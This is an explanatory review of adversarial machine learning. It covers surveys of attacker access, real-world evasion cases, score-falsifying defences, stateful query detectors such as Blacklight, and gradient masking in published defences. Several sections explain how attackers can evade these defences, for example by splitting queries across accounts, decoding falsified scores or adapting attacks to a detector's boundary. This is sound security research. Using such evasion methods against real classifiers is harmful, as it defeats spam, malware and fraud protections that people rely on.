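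A third of respondents (32.8%) said that outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs, but could not access the model or its training data. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access. Another 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the result, which leaves an attacker only transfer attacks or guesswork. Only 4.1% let outsiders submit inputs and also see the model itself, as a white-box attack requires.

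Grosse and colleagues also asked in their survey how many queries were possible. They compared the answers with 11 published black-box attacks, sorted by the smallest number of queries each needed.

| Number of queries | Respondents who allowed it | Attacks that needed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
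| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research overestimates attackers' access, because few systems set their query limit at the number most attacks need. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries can also run wherever the limit is higher. The rows above 1,000 add up to 24.1% of respondents, so such an attack would have enough queries against about a quarter of these systems. More importantly, access tends to be either very restricted or unlimited, as many operators allow almost no queries and a sizeable minority hadn't set any limit.

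Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether they had ever encountered an attack, but their main findings concern access. They cite an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion in the wild, and say that few AI security incidents are known. They suggest that this may be partly because only a small share of systems is exposed.

That explanation doesn't work well for spam filters, which have to accept messages from anyone. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America. Respondents could report only the access routes they knew about, so real exposure may be higher. It is also unclear whether practitioners would recognise an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) quotes an earlier study in which practitioners often didn't distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems.

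### The cases in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes case studies. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) notes that some of these come from the wild and others from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test it. We therefore can't use the number of entries to count how many criminals have attacked a classifier. According to the same paper, the attacker typically starts by finding a way to query the model without limit.

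Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined whether supposedly real attacks were real. They counted an attack only if it took place outside academia, the target organisation didn't want it, and the attacker meant harm. They examined eight cases, most from ATLAS and the rest from well-known papers that claimed to be practical, and found that such cases often didn't meet these criteria.

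The reasons varied. In some cases the attacker would have had an easier way to reach the same goal, or would have gained nothing by succeeding. Other attacks took place only on curated research data, or were tests of live products by academics who meant no harm. Sometimes an outsider had reported a real weakness to the company, which fixed it, but nobody had confirmed that a criminal ever used it.

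Raff and colleagues list three of the eight as evasion:

- The antivirus product Cylance had a list of features that marked a file as harmless. Outsiders worked out the list from the product and added items from it to malicious files, which then passed. They reported the flaw to the company. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters.
- A spam filter from Proofpoint added data about its analysis to the emails it handled. The attackers used this to train a substitute for a transfer attack.
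- The third case, "Government Tax Theft", is the only one of the eight that they class as black-box evasion, and the only one of these three whose name suggests a criminal.

Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would wear a hat with a printed sticker to hide from face recognition, because the conspicuous sticker would attract the attention that the wearer is trying to avoid. The example appears under poisoning, although it is a test-time attack.

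They left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. That makes sense for a study of automated attacks, but Apruzzese's group found this kind of attack most often, so we can't use the eight cases to estimate how often people fool classifiers overall.

### Why the frequency matters

Like Goodfellow, Raff and colleagues weigh a robust classifier's lower accuracy against the frequency of attacks, and they use a simple model to do it. Suppose an ordinary classifier has accuracy $A$ and fails on every attack. A robust one is less accurate by $z$, but makes no more mistakes on attacks than on ordinary inputs. If a fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks and all mistakes cost the same, the two break even when

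$$z = Ap$$

With $A = 95\%$ and $p = 1\%$, the robust classifier is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. Robust training usually lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points and is expensive, so they advise most companies against it.

The result changes quickly if attacks are more expensive than ordinary mistakes, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If each successful attack costs $k$ times as much, the same reasoning gives

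$$z = \frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

With $k = 10$, the company could accept a drop in accuracy of 8.7 percentage points, and the robust classifier would be worth using at 86.3% accuracy. A bank that loses a large loan to a fraudster might well have a higher $k$. The advice therefore depends on $k$ and $p$, and we can learn very little about $p$ from the incident lists.

### Is there nothing to find, or is nobody finding it?

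Few cases have been recorded, perhaps because attackers do not need refined methods or because they use them without leaving much trace.

Old tricks still work, and skilled people have left their better tools unused, as we would expect if attackers don't need refined methods. Phishers still blur logos, and the Kaspersky team gave up its plan to train substitutes. Malware authors can use widely available packing tools, which disguise a program's contents, and Raff and colleagues consider this easier than designing an adversarial example. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that stealing a model by breaking into the computer that stores it is easier than reconstructing it through carefully chosen queries.

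This explanation also implies that refined attacks should appear first where crude ones have stopped working and attackers can study the product on their own machines. Antivirus software is the obvious place to look. The Cylance case did involve antivirus software, but researchers would also look there first, for the same reasons.

If refined attacks do happen but leave few traces, the records would look much as they do now. A message that passes a filter sets off no alarm, and a victim who later loses money has no reason to ask how the filter scored it. Operators' logs might show long runs of nearly identical inputs from one source, ending with one that passed, or harmful inputs that the classifier passed with high confidence although nothing about them looked unusual. An incident database, a questionnaire or a review of pages the classifier was unsure about would miss both patterns.

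So the low counts hardly help to decide between the two explanations. Direct evidence that simple tricks work favours the first, at least for spam and phishing. There is no comparable evidence of hidden, refined attacks, though there is good reason to expect it would be hard to find. Both explanations could be partly right, with many attackers blurring logos and a few using more sophisticated methods.

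The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper also refers to gradients, and so leaves out a large part of this subject. Neither the Square Attack nor Lowd and Meek's spammer computes them. Suppose a phisher puts up 20 versions of a page, each with a differently damaged logo, and keeps the one that stays off the blocklist. That is an indiscriminate label-only attack. But anyone who later finds the surviving page will see only a blurred logo, and can't tell whether it was the phisher's first guess or the last of many.

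Companies could measure some of this. Raff and colleagues recommend that they check a random sample of their classifier's decisions by hand, which would include the confident ones that the phishing study missed. If a company checked 3,000 random decisions and found no attacks, it could be about 95% sure that attacks made up less than 0.1% of its traffic. An audit would still not reveal how an attacker had made a harmful input. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain for now is to ask the attacker, and they call for forensic methods that can recognise a computed adversarial example.

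## Can the operator stop the search?

An operator who can't remove a classifier's mistakes may still be able to make them harder to find. An outsider has to use the interface to search for them, and the operator decides what each answer contains, how long to store each query and what happens to the account that sent it.

### Giving less away

The simplest step an operator can take is to return the label without a score. This rules out ZOO, SimBA and the Square Attack, and leaves the outsider with label-only methods. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that, against image classifiers with no defence, HopSkipJump needed about 20,000 to 24,000 queries to find an adversarial example and the Boundary Attack about 30,000 to 35,000. The Square Attack, which uses the score, often needs a few dozen. Newer label-only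 attacks have narrowed the gap, but hiding the score still makes the search much longer.

But many customers want the score. A website that uses Perspective needs it to choose its own threshold for flagging comments. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives two other examples: medical systems, which should act only on confident answers, and software that recognises unfamiliar inputs by a small gap between the top two scores.

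Rounding the scores gives only partial protection. In the three-feature spam filter used earlier, raising and lowering feature 3 by 0.1 gave scores of 0.7408 and 0.7211, so the attacker could tell which way to change it. If the filter rounds to one decimal place, both scores become 0.7 and the attacker can't tell. But raising and lowering the feature by 0.5 gives 0.78 and 0.68, which round to 0.8 and 0.7, so the attacker can find the direction again by taking larger steps. The attack that Bhagoji's group tested against rounded scores did not increase its step size in this way.

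### Scores that mislead

Several recent defences return falsified scores. They distort the gap between the top label's score and the runner-up's, which a score-based attacker tries to shrink until it falls below zero and the label changes.

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the possible gaps into intervals and reverses the order within each one. The gaps are measured in the model's raw scores, or logits, which can be larger than 1. If the intervals are 6 units long, a true gap of 5 appears as 1 and a true gap of 2 appears as 4, so an attacker who looks for smaller gaps moves the wrong way. An attacker who knows about the defence looks for larger gaps instead. A second version converts true gaps to reported ones along a wave rather than straight lines, but two groups showed in 2026 that an attacker can beat it by changing direction whenever progress stops.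 In Dashtbani and colleagues' test, this raised the Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, although successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tried to mislead attackers in both directions. They divide each interval into many narrow stripes. As the true gap falls, the gap shown also falls in every other stripe, but in the remaining stripes it starts much lower and rises. The table compares their main settings with the first version of AAA for a few gaps.

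| True gap | Gap shown by AAA | Gap shown by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 5.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 5.10 | 0.90 | 5.37 |
| 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | 1.10 | 5.23 |
| 4.50 | 1.50 | 0.45 |

Suppose the attacker tries a change that lowers the true gap from 5.10 to 5.00. The gap shown drops from 5.37 to 0.30, so the attacker keeps the change. The next two improvements, to 4.90 and 4.50, look like setbacks, while a step back to 5.50 looks like progress. Reversing direction doesn't help for long, because the attacker then goes wrong in the other stripes.

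An attacker who knows the two constants in the formula can tell which kind of stripe an answer came from and convert every answer back to the true gap, although Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell the stripes apart. With these settings, the gap shown, measured from the start of the interval, is always between 0 and 1.8 in a misleading stripe and between 1.8 and 6 in an honest one. For example, a shown gap of 0.30 must come from a misleading stripe, where the gap shown is 1.8 minus 0.3 times the true gap, so the true gap is 5. None of the four search rules in the experiments did this conversion, so the results apply only to attackers who don't know the constants or don't use them.

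Random Logit Scaling takes a different approach. For each query, it multiplies all the raw scores by a random number $m$, typically between 0.5 and 10. The label stays the same because the order of the scores does. In a two-label filter, the score becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-mz}}$$

The seed of the three-feature filter has $z = 1$. If the filter draws $m = 0.5$, the attacker sees a score of 0.62. If the next draw is $m = 5$, a better message with $z = 0.8$ gets a score of 0.98 and looks worse. An attack that keeps only improvements will soon accept a change because of a low draw, and may then find no message that appears to score lower.

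An attacker's obvious response is to repeat each query and average the answers. With ten repeats, the Square Attack's success rate against the defended model rose from 40% to 55%. Drawing $m$ from the range 0.5 to 1,000 kept the rate at 43%, but the score then gave customers almost no information. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the calibration error, which is the average mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to 4.5%. This matched the model's error rate on ordinary images, so the calibration error was the same as if the model had always reported 100% confidence.

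An attacker can also do better than averaging if the service returns scores for at least three labels. Multiplying by $m$ stretches every gap between scores by the same factor. If the raw scores are 4, 3 and 1, the gap between first and second place is a third of the gap between first and third, whatever $m$ is. An attacker who tracks this ratio gets a signal without any randomness, unless rounding has erased the smaller scores. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging but did not report testing the ratio.

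The third proposal, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), doesn't rely on randomness. It uses the model's own gradients to work out which direction the attacker would want to move from each input, then looks for a nearby set of probabilities that keeps the top label but points the attacker in a different direction. On average, the changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.33 for random scaling. Each answer takes about 15% longer because of the extra calculation.

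The attacker still gets some useful information, so the search slows but doesn't stop. On ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle between the true direction and the direction implied by the scores ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. At 50 degrees, a small step still lowers the true gap 64% as much as a step in the best direction would. An attacker who tries random steps and keeps those that seem to help would misjudge about 28% of small steps, since the chance of misjudging one is the angle divided by 180 degrees.

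The next table shows the Square Attack's success rates. "Informed" is the most successful of the modified attacks that each group tested. The models and query limits differ between rows, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

| Defence | Target | No defence | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, first version | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 98% | 27% | 78% |
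| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 98% | 28% | 39% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 40% | 55% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 36% | 43% |
| Gradient confusion | ViT, ImageNet | 98% | 34% | 30% |

None of these defences reduces accuracy, because they don't change the labels. By contrast, a defence that adds noise to the input made the WideResNet-50 model misclassify 4% of the images it had previously got right.

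The results in the last column are weaker evidence for the defences than they appear. Against Dashed Line Defense, the best informed attack sometimes accepted changes that seemed to set it back, to escape traps. That attack succeeded only 42% of the time with no defence at all, and the defence lowered its success rate by only three percentage points. Against gradient confusion, both informed attacks did worse than the ordinary one. One averaged the answers to repeated queries, which doesn't help when the answers never vary, and the other was designed to beat AAA. Neither test shows how well an attack designed to beat gradient confusion could do.

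If the label is always correct, an attacker can ignore falsified scores and run a label-only attack, as both Fu's and Dashtbani's groups acknowledge. Falsifying scores therefore can't protect a classifier better than returning no scores. It is better than returning none only if customers can still use the scores, and the random scaling results suggest that the settings that confuse attackers most also make the scores least useful to customers.

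Misleading scores can't protect a seed that is misclassified before the attack uses them. On ImageNet, the Square Attack still succeeded on 49% of photographs under random scaling over the wider range, and the successful attacks took an average of only 14 queries. The attack's opening stripes probably flipped many of these labels before it used any scores, and an indiscriminate attacker would choose exactly these photographs.

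### Watching the queries

A search leaves a trail, because the attacker has to submit many slightly different versions of the same input. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector that looks for this. An image encoder gives similar pictures similar lists of numbers, and the detector stores these lists in a temporary memory. For each new query $x$, it finds the $k$ most similar earlier ones, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and computes

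$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|e(x)-e(x_i)\|$$

where $e$ is the encoder. If this average distance is below a threshold, the detector flags the query.

Averaging the distances keeps the detector from flagging customers who happen to send a few similar pictures. Suppose $k = 3$ and the threshold is 1. If a customer uploads three photos of the same dog along with other pictures, the third photo might be at distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 5 from its nearest neighbours. The average is 1.9, which is above the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm. If an attacker's latest query is at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from earlier ones, the average is 0.3, and the detector raises the alarm.

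Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. At a million queries a day, that rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Real traffic could produce many more, because customers don't send images in random order. A security camera, for instance, sends thousands of nearly identical frames.

An attacker can also spread queries across several accounts. If the detector keeps a separate memory for each account and needs 50 similar earlier queries to raise an alarm, 1,000 queries split evenly over 20 accounts won't trigger it. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) also objected that training the encoder was so complex that the detector had only been built for small datasets such as CIFAR-10. It added that comparing queries took so much computation that the detector cleared its memory after every detection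 and caught only a small share of an attack's queries, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed.

Blacklight uses one memory for all accounts. It first rounds each pixel value coarsely, so that most small changes disappear. It then cuts the picture into short windows and computes a fingerprint for each one, a code that is the same for identical windows and almost certainly different otherwise. If enough of a new query's fingerprints are already in the memory, Blacklight flags the query. Looking up fingerprints takes much less computation than measuring the distance to every stored picture.

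But fingerprints only approximate similarity, and two pictures that look the same to a person can share hardly any fingerprints. The detector is in effect a second classifier, which labels queries as suspicious or not, and it has its own decision boundary. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for that boundary too. Their attacker uses the detector's responses to learn how different two queries must be to avoid detection, then adapts an existing attack to keep its queries that far apart. The researchers concluded that the detectors of the time fail against attackers who adapt in this way.

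Lee and colleagues repeated the attack on a small scale, with 20 images from each dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight on ImageNet, the adapted HopSkipJump succeeded 35% of the time and the adapted Boundary Attack 55% of the time. Neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. The researchers also found a simpler way to evade Blacklight that needs little probing of the detector.

Operators could flag queries that are less alike, but that would cause more false alarms. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test. Their system first groups similar queries, using a loose threshold and secret randomness that makes its boundary harder to find. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system tracks the classifier's score for the first query's label over time. In an attack, each query builds on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores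 of harmless lookalikes to vary independently.

They measure the drift with the Ljung–Box test, a standard check of whether the values in a series depend on earlier ones:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{\rho_j^2}{n-j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $\rho_j$ is the correlation between scores that are $j$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest separation considered. The system raises an alarm if a $Q$ this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time. With 15 queries and only neighbouring scores compared ($h = 1$), the threshold is a $Q$ of about 5.0, or a correlation of about 0.53. A score that falls by the same amount with every query has a correlation of 0.8 and a $Q$ of 11.7, so the system would flag it.

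The operator can run this test even if customers see only labels, since the operator always has the scores. Lee and colleagues also gave both detectors 100 sequences of successive camera frames. Theirs raised no false alarms, while Blacklight's default version wrongly flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. But a camera that watches something slowly approach would probably produce drifting scores too, so their detector might flag other footage.

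In a larger test, they hid 50 attack queries among 7,000 harmless ones:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The paper defines its false-alarm figures in two ways, so it isn't clear what they mean. If 6% is the share of harmless queries that the system flagged, the system raised about 420 false alarms to catch 50 attack queries. If 6% is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, it raised only about three. An operator who planned to ban accounts automatically would need to know which definition applies.

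The test of attackers who adapt is also incomplete. Lee and colleagues ran it only against the first stage, where the adapted attacks never succeeded. With 20 images per test, a true success rate as high as 14% could still produce no successes, and a much lower rate would satisfy an indiscriminate attacker. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores, for example by adding similar queries just to disguise it.

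The system may also detect an attack too late. It took an average of about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The Square Attack's median against an undefended ResNet-50 was 11 queries, so a typical attack would be over before the system had collected the 15 it needs. To save memory, the system also discards the groups that have gone longest without a new query, so an attacker who waits long enough between queries may never build up a suspicious group.

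Lee and colleagues also describe a detector that flags accounts sending many queries for which the top two scores are almost equal, because attackers spend much of their time near the decision boundary. They object that by the time an account is flagged, the attacker is close to success and can finish from another account.

### When a blocked query costs more

Query counts in this field weight every query equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023), Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr argue that this is wrong for classifiers that detect harmful content. A query labeled harmless attracts no attention, but one labeled harmful may get the account slowed down or suspended. An attacker should therefore care less about the total number of queries than about how many the classifier labels harmful.

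This can change the best strategy, as it could for the spammer who measured the word "minutes" against a five-word filter. The spammer halved the range to get from 16 copies to the minimum of four, which took four queries, and the filter blocked two of them. Removing one copy at a time would have taken 13 queries, but the filter would have blocked only the last, with three copies.

Suppose that a query costs 1 cent, and that a blocked one also costs the spammer an account, which brings its price to 50 cents:

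| Search | Passed | Blocked | Cost if all queries cost 1 cent | Cost if blocked queries cost 50 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the range | 2 | 2 | 4 cents | $1.02 |
| One copy at a time | 12 | 1 | 13 cents | 62 cents |

Halving costs a third as much as the slow search when all queries have the same price. At the second set of prices, the slow search costs about 40% less than halving. The two searches cost the same when a blocked query costs ten times as much as one that passes.

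The same reasoning changes the ranking of whole attacks. The Square Attack starts from an input that the classifier catches and stops at the first success, so if it takes 170 queries, 169 of them are blocked. HopSkipJump works at the boundary, and about half of its test queries fall on each side. A label-only attack that took 300 queries like these would have about 150 blocked. If a blocked query counted more than about eight times as much as one that passed, this attack would have a lower total than the Square Attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that existing label-only attacks still make a great many queries that the classifier catches. They redesigned several to make fewer, though the new versions often need more queries in total.

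Operators can make accounts harder to replace, for example by requiring a phone number or a deposit, so that an attacker loses more when a query is blocked. Unlike the detectors above, this doesn't require the operator to decide whether two queries are similar. But it also penalizes honest customers whenever the classifier wrongly flags them. And it makes no sense for a service that labels ordinary photographs, because none of the labels it returns is a sign of bad intent.

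A high price also raises only the cost of the search. Against a filter that misses 2% of spam, the test set attack averages 49 blocked queries before its first success, which would cost about $24.50 at the prices above. After that, each copy of the successful message costs 1 cent until the operator changes the filter.

### Searches the operator never sees

A transfer attack may need only one submission to the target, so the operator has no scores to falsify and no series of similar queries to detect. Charging a high price for blocked queries adds only a little to the costs of attackers who expect most of their examples to fail. At a success rate of one in three, an attacker would average two blocked queries before the first success and pay about a dollar in total.

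The test set attack does need queries, but they can be unrelated to one another. A detector that looks for similar pictures wouldn't flag fifty different photographs as a search. It could detect the attack only once the attacker reuses the photograph that worked, and by then the attack has succeeded at least once.

An attacker with many accounts can defeat a detector that stores each account's queries separately, and can get around limits on each customer's queries. A detector with a shared store, such as Blacklight, can still connect similar queries from different accounts, but the operator then has to decide which of those accounts to punish. If the operator closes an account when a query is blocked, the attacker loses only the cost of a new account.

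None of these measures works against an attacker who has a copy of the product. People who tested Cylance's antivirus software could examine it on their own computers, and Google had published the model that Gmail used to route attachments. An attacker with a copy can make millions of queries that the operator never sees, then send a single file that has already worked on that copy. A product that must return labels to its users will also return them to the attacker. The operator can still vary the copies or update them often, though both have the limits discussed earlier.

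## What did these attacks show about defences that seemed to work?

The operators in the last section try to hide a classifier's mistakes from outsiders rather than fix them. Researchers have also published many defences meant to remove the mistakes, and usually test them against an attacker who has full access to the model and follows its gradient. This attacker found almost no mistakes in many defended models, yet the mistakes were still there. The defences had only made the gradient useless, an effect called gradient masking. Some of the earliest evidence of gradient masking came from attacks that never used the target's gradient.

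### A flat loss curve

Take a spam filter with a single input number $x$. It computes $z = 3 - 10x$ and labels the message spam when $z$ is at least 0. The seed is at $x = 0$, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.4. At $x = 0.4$, $z$ is −1, so there is a mistake within the budget. Now suppose that the defender multiplies $z$ by 1,000. No label changes, because $z$ keeps its sign, but the loss looks very different:

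| $x$ | Label | Loss, original filter | Loss, $z$ multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | spam | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.1 | spam | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.2 | spam | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.3 | spam | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | legitimate | 1.31 | 1,000 |

The zeros stand for numbers such as $e^{-3000}$, which are too small for a computer to store. In the original filter, the gradient at the seed is 0.47, so the attacker raises $x$ and reaches the misclassified input. In the second filter, the gradient is exactly zero, so the attack never moves from the seed. A tester who relied on this attack would call the second filter robust, although both filters make the same mistakes.

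An attacker who ignores the gradient can submit $x = 0.4$ and read the label. An attacker whose substitute resembles the original filter can follow the substitute's gradient to the same point. But estimating the gradient from tiny steps, as ZOO does, would fail here because the scores just to either side of the seed are both 1. The steps have to be long enough to leave the flat stretch, as the Square Attack's are, because it uses the whole perturbation budget from the first query.

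Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradient was almost entirely zero, so the standard gradient attack achieved very little. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes no labels, made the attack a much more accurate test of its robustness. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in models that read voters' ballots and traced them to the same cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. After training, those models were often completely confident in one label.

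### Distillation and the substitute

Defensive distillation, which Papernot's group proposed, flattens the curve in a similar way. Engineers train one network, soften its probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a "temperature", and train a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities. Removing the temperature afterwards leaves the second network with very large raw scores and very small gradients near its training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that this mitigated two gradient attacks of the time, including the fast gradient sign method.

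Papernot and colleagues tested that method on distilled MNIST networks. It failed when they computed the changes on the distilled network itself, but succeeded at all three temperatures they tried when they used a substitute trained on that network's labels. They suggested that the substitute had learned the target's labels but still had useful gradients because it was not distilled. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade distillation, and explained that it destroyed gradients instead of reducing the model's error.

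The same experiments exposed a weak form of adversarial training. Papernot and colleagues trained networks on one-step adversarial examples and compared attacks from the inside and the outside:

| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in attack | Errors, computed on the target | Errors, computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
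| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, the attacker who couldn't see the model did far better than the one who could. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how this can happen. A one-step attack assumes that the loss keeps rising at the slope it has at the seed. A network trained on such attacks can learn to bend the loss sharply near each training image, which makes that slope a poor guide to the loss further away. The attacks generated from the network during training are then weak, so it never learns to resist strong ones.

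### Testing without gradients

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this gap a definition. Let $L$ be a model's error under the worst allowed changes, and $\hat L(f)$ its error under the changes that a particular attack $f$ finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$L - \hat L(f)$$

Nobody can compute $L$ exactly for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it, and therefore on the obscurity too. Uesato's group used SPSA, a gradient-free method much like the natural evolution strategies described earlier, except that every entry in each random direction is +1 or −1.

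Uesato and colleagues attacked a classifier that compresses each picture as a JPEG before labelling it. Compression rounds numbers off, so the complete system has no usable gradient, and the defence's designers had therefore computed attacks on the undefended network and transferred them. When Uesato's team repeated that test on ImageNet, the defended system kept 15% accuracy. SPSA, applied to the complete system, reduced it to 0%. The team also attacked PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make a picture more typical of the training data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against a transferred attack and 10% against SPSA.

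Black-box attacks could also make a defence look stronger than it was. A network that cleaned up images before classification won a 2017 defence competition against more than 100 attacks from opponents who didn't know the defence. When Uesato and colleagues re-tested it, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy against a transfer attack. They then treated the cleaning network and the classifier as one model, followed its gradient, and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

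### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The nine were those whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used rounding or other operations that have no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

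Most of their attacks repaired the gradient instead of avoiding it. Suppose that a defence $g$ cleans a picture before the classifier $f$ sees it, and that $g(x)$ is close to $x$. The attacker runs the real defence to get $g(x)$ but computes the gradient as if the cleaning step had changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

This is slightly wrong at every step, but accurate enough over many steps to find an input the classifier gets wrong. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The table gives four of the seven results.

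| Defence | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of on/off switches), with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. They cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato's group reached under the same perturbation budget without using the defence's gradient. The thermometer encoding result is worse than it looks, because adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had weakened the attack that the designers used in training, so the network was trained on weak adversarial examples.

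### When the weaker attacker does better

Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for a defence whose reported accuracy is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker. Let $R(a)$ be the accuracy that remains after attack $a$. An attacker with full access can always ignore the extra information and run a black-box attack, so

$$\min_{a \,\in\, \text{full access}} R(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \,\in\, \text{black-box}} R(a)$$

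If a paper reports higher accuracy against a full-access attack than against a black-box one, its full-access attack must have missed something. The paper on thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against its own full-access attack and 67% against examples transferred from another model, so a reader could have spotted the problem without running any code. Gilmer and colleagues give another example, in which a defence appeared more accurate against an attacker who would accept any wrong label than against one who needed a particular label.

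Athalye and colleagues list further signs, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, random guesses succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail, or accuracy hardly falling as the allowed changes grow. A later paper reported nearly 40% accuracy for its defence when every pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn any picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier could really be that accurate on a balanced ten-class test.

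The absence of an inversion is much less informative, though recent papers still rely on it. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for the Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, and takes their similarity to the gradient-based results as a sign of genuine robustness. But all of these attacks could have missed the same classifier mistakes, particularly if nobody adapted them to the defence. *Fluently Lying* (2026) draws a more careful conclusion about an object detector on which transferred attacks had no effect and gradient attacks had a large one. It says this pattern is inconsistent with masked gradients but notes that it tried no query-based attacks.

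### A standard test and its gaps

By 2020 so many defences had failed that Croce and Hein proposed a fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, as the minimum test for any new defence. Most papers had tested their defences only with projected gradient descent (PGD), which attacks in repeated small steps, or with weaker versions of it. AutoAttack runs two improved versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a third gradient attack called FAB, and the Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

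One of the PGD versions replaces the usual loss with

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. As with random scaling in the last section, multiplying every score by the same number leaves such a ratio unchanged, so the trick in the one-number filter would no longer work on a classifier with at least three labels. The Square Attack covers cases in which no choice of loss gives a helpful gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it beat the suite's other attacks on all nine MNIST models in the AutoAttack study.

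Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard with evaluations of more than 120 models.

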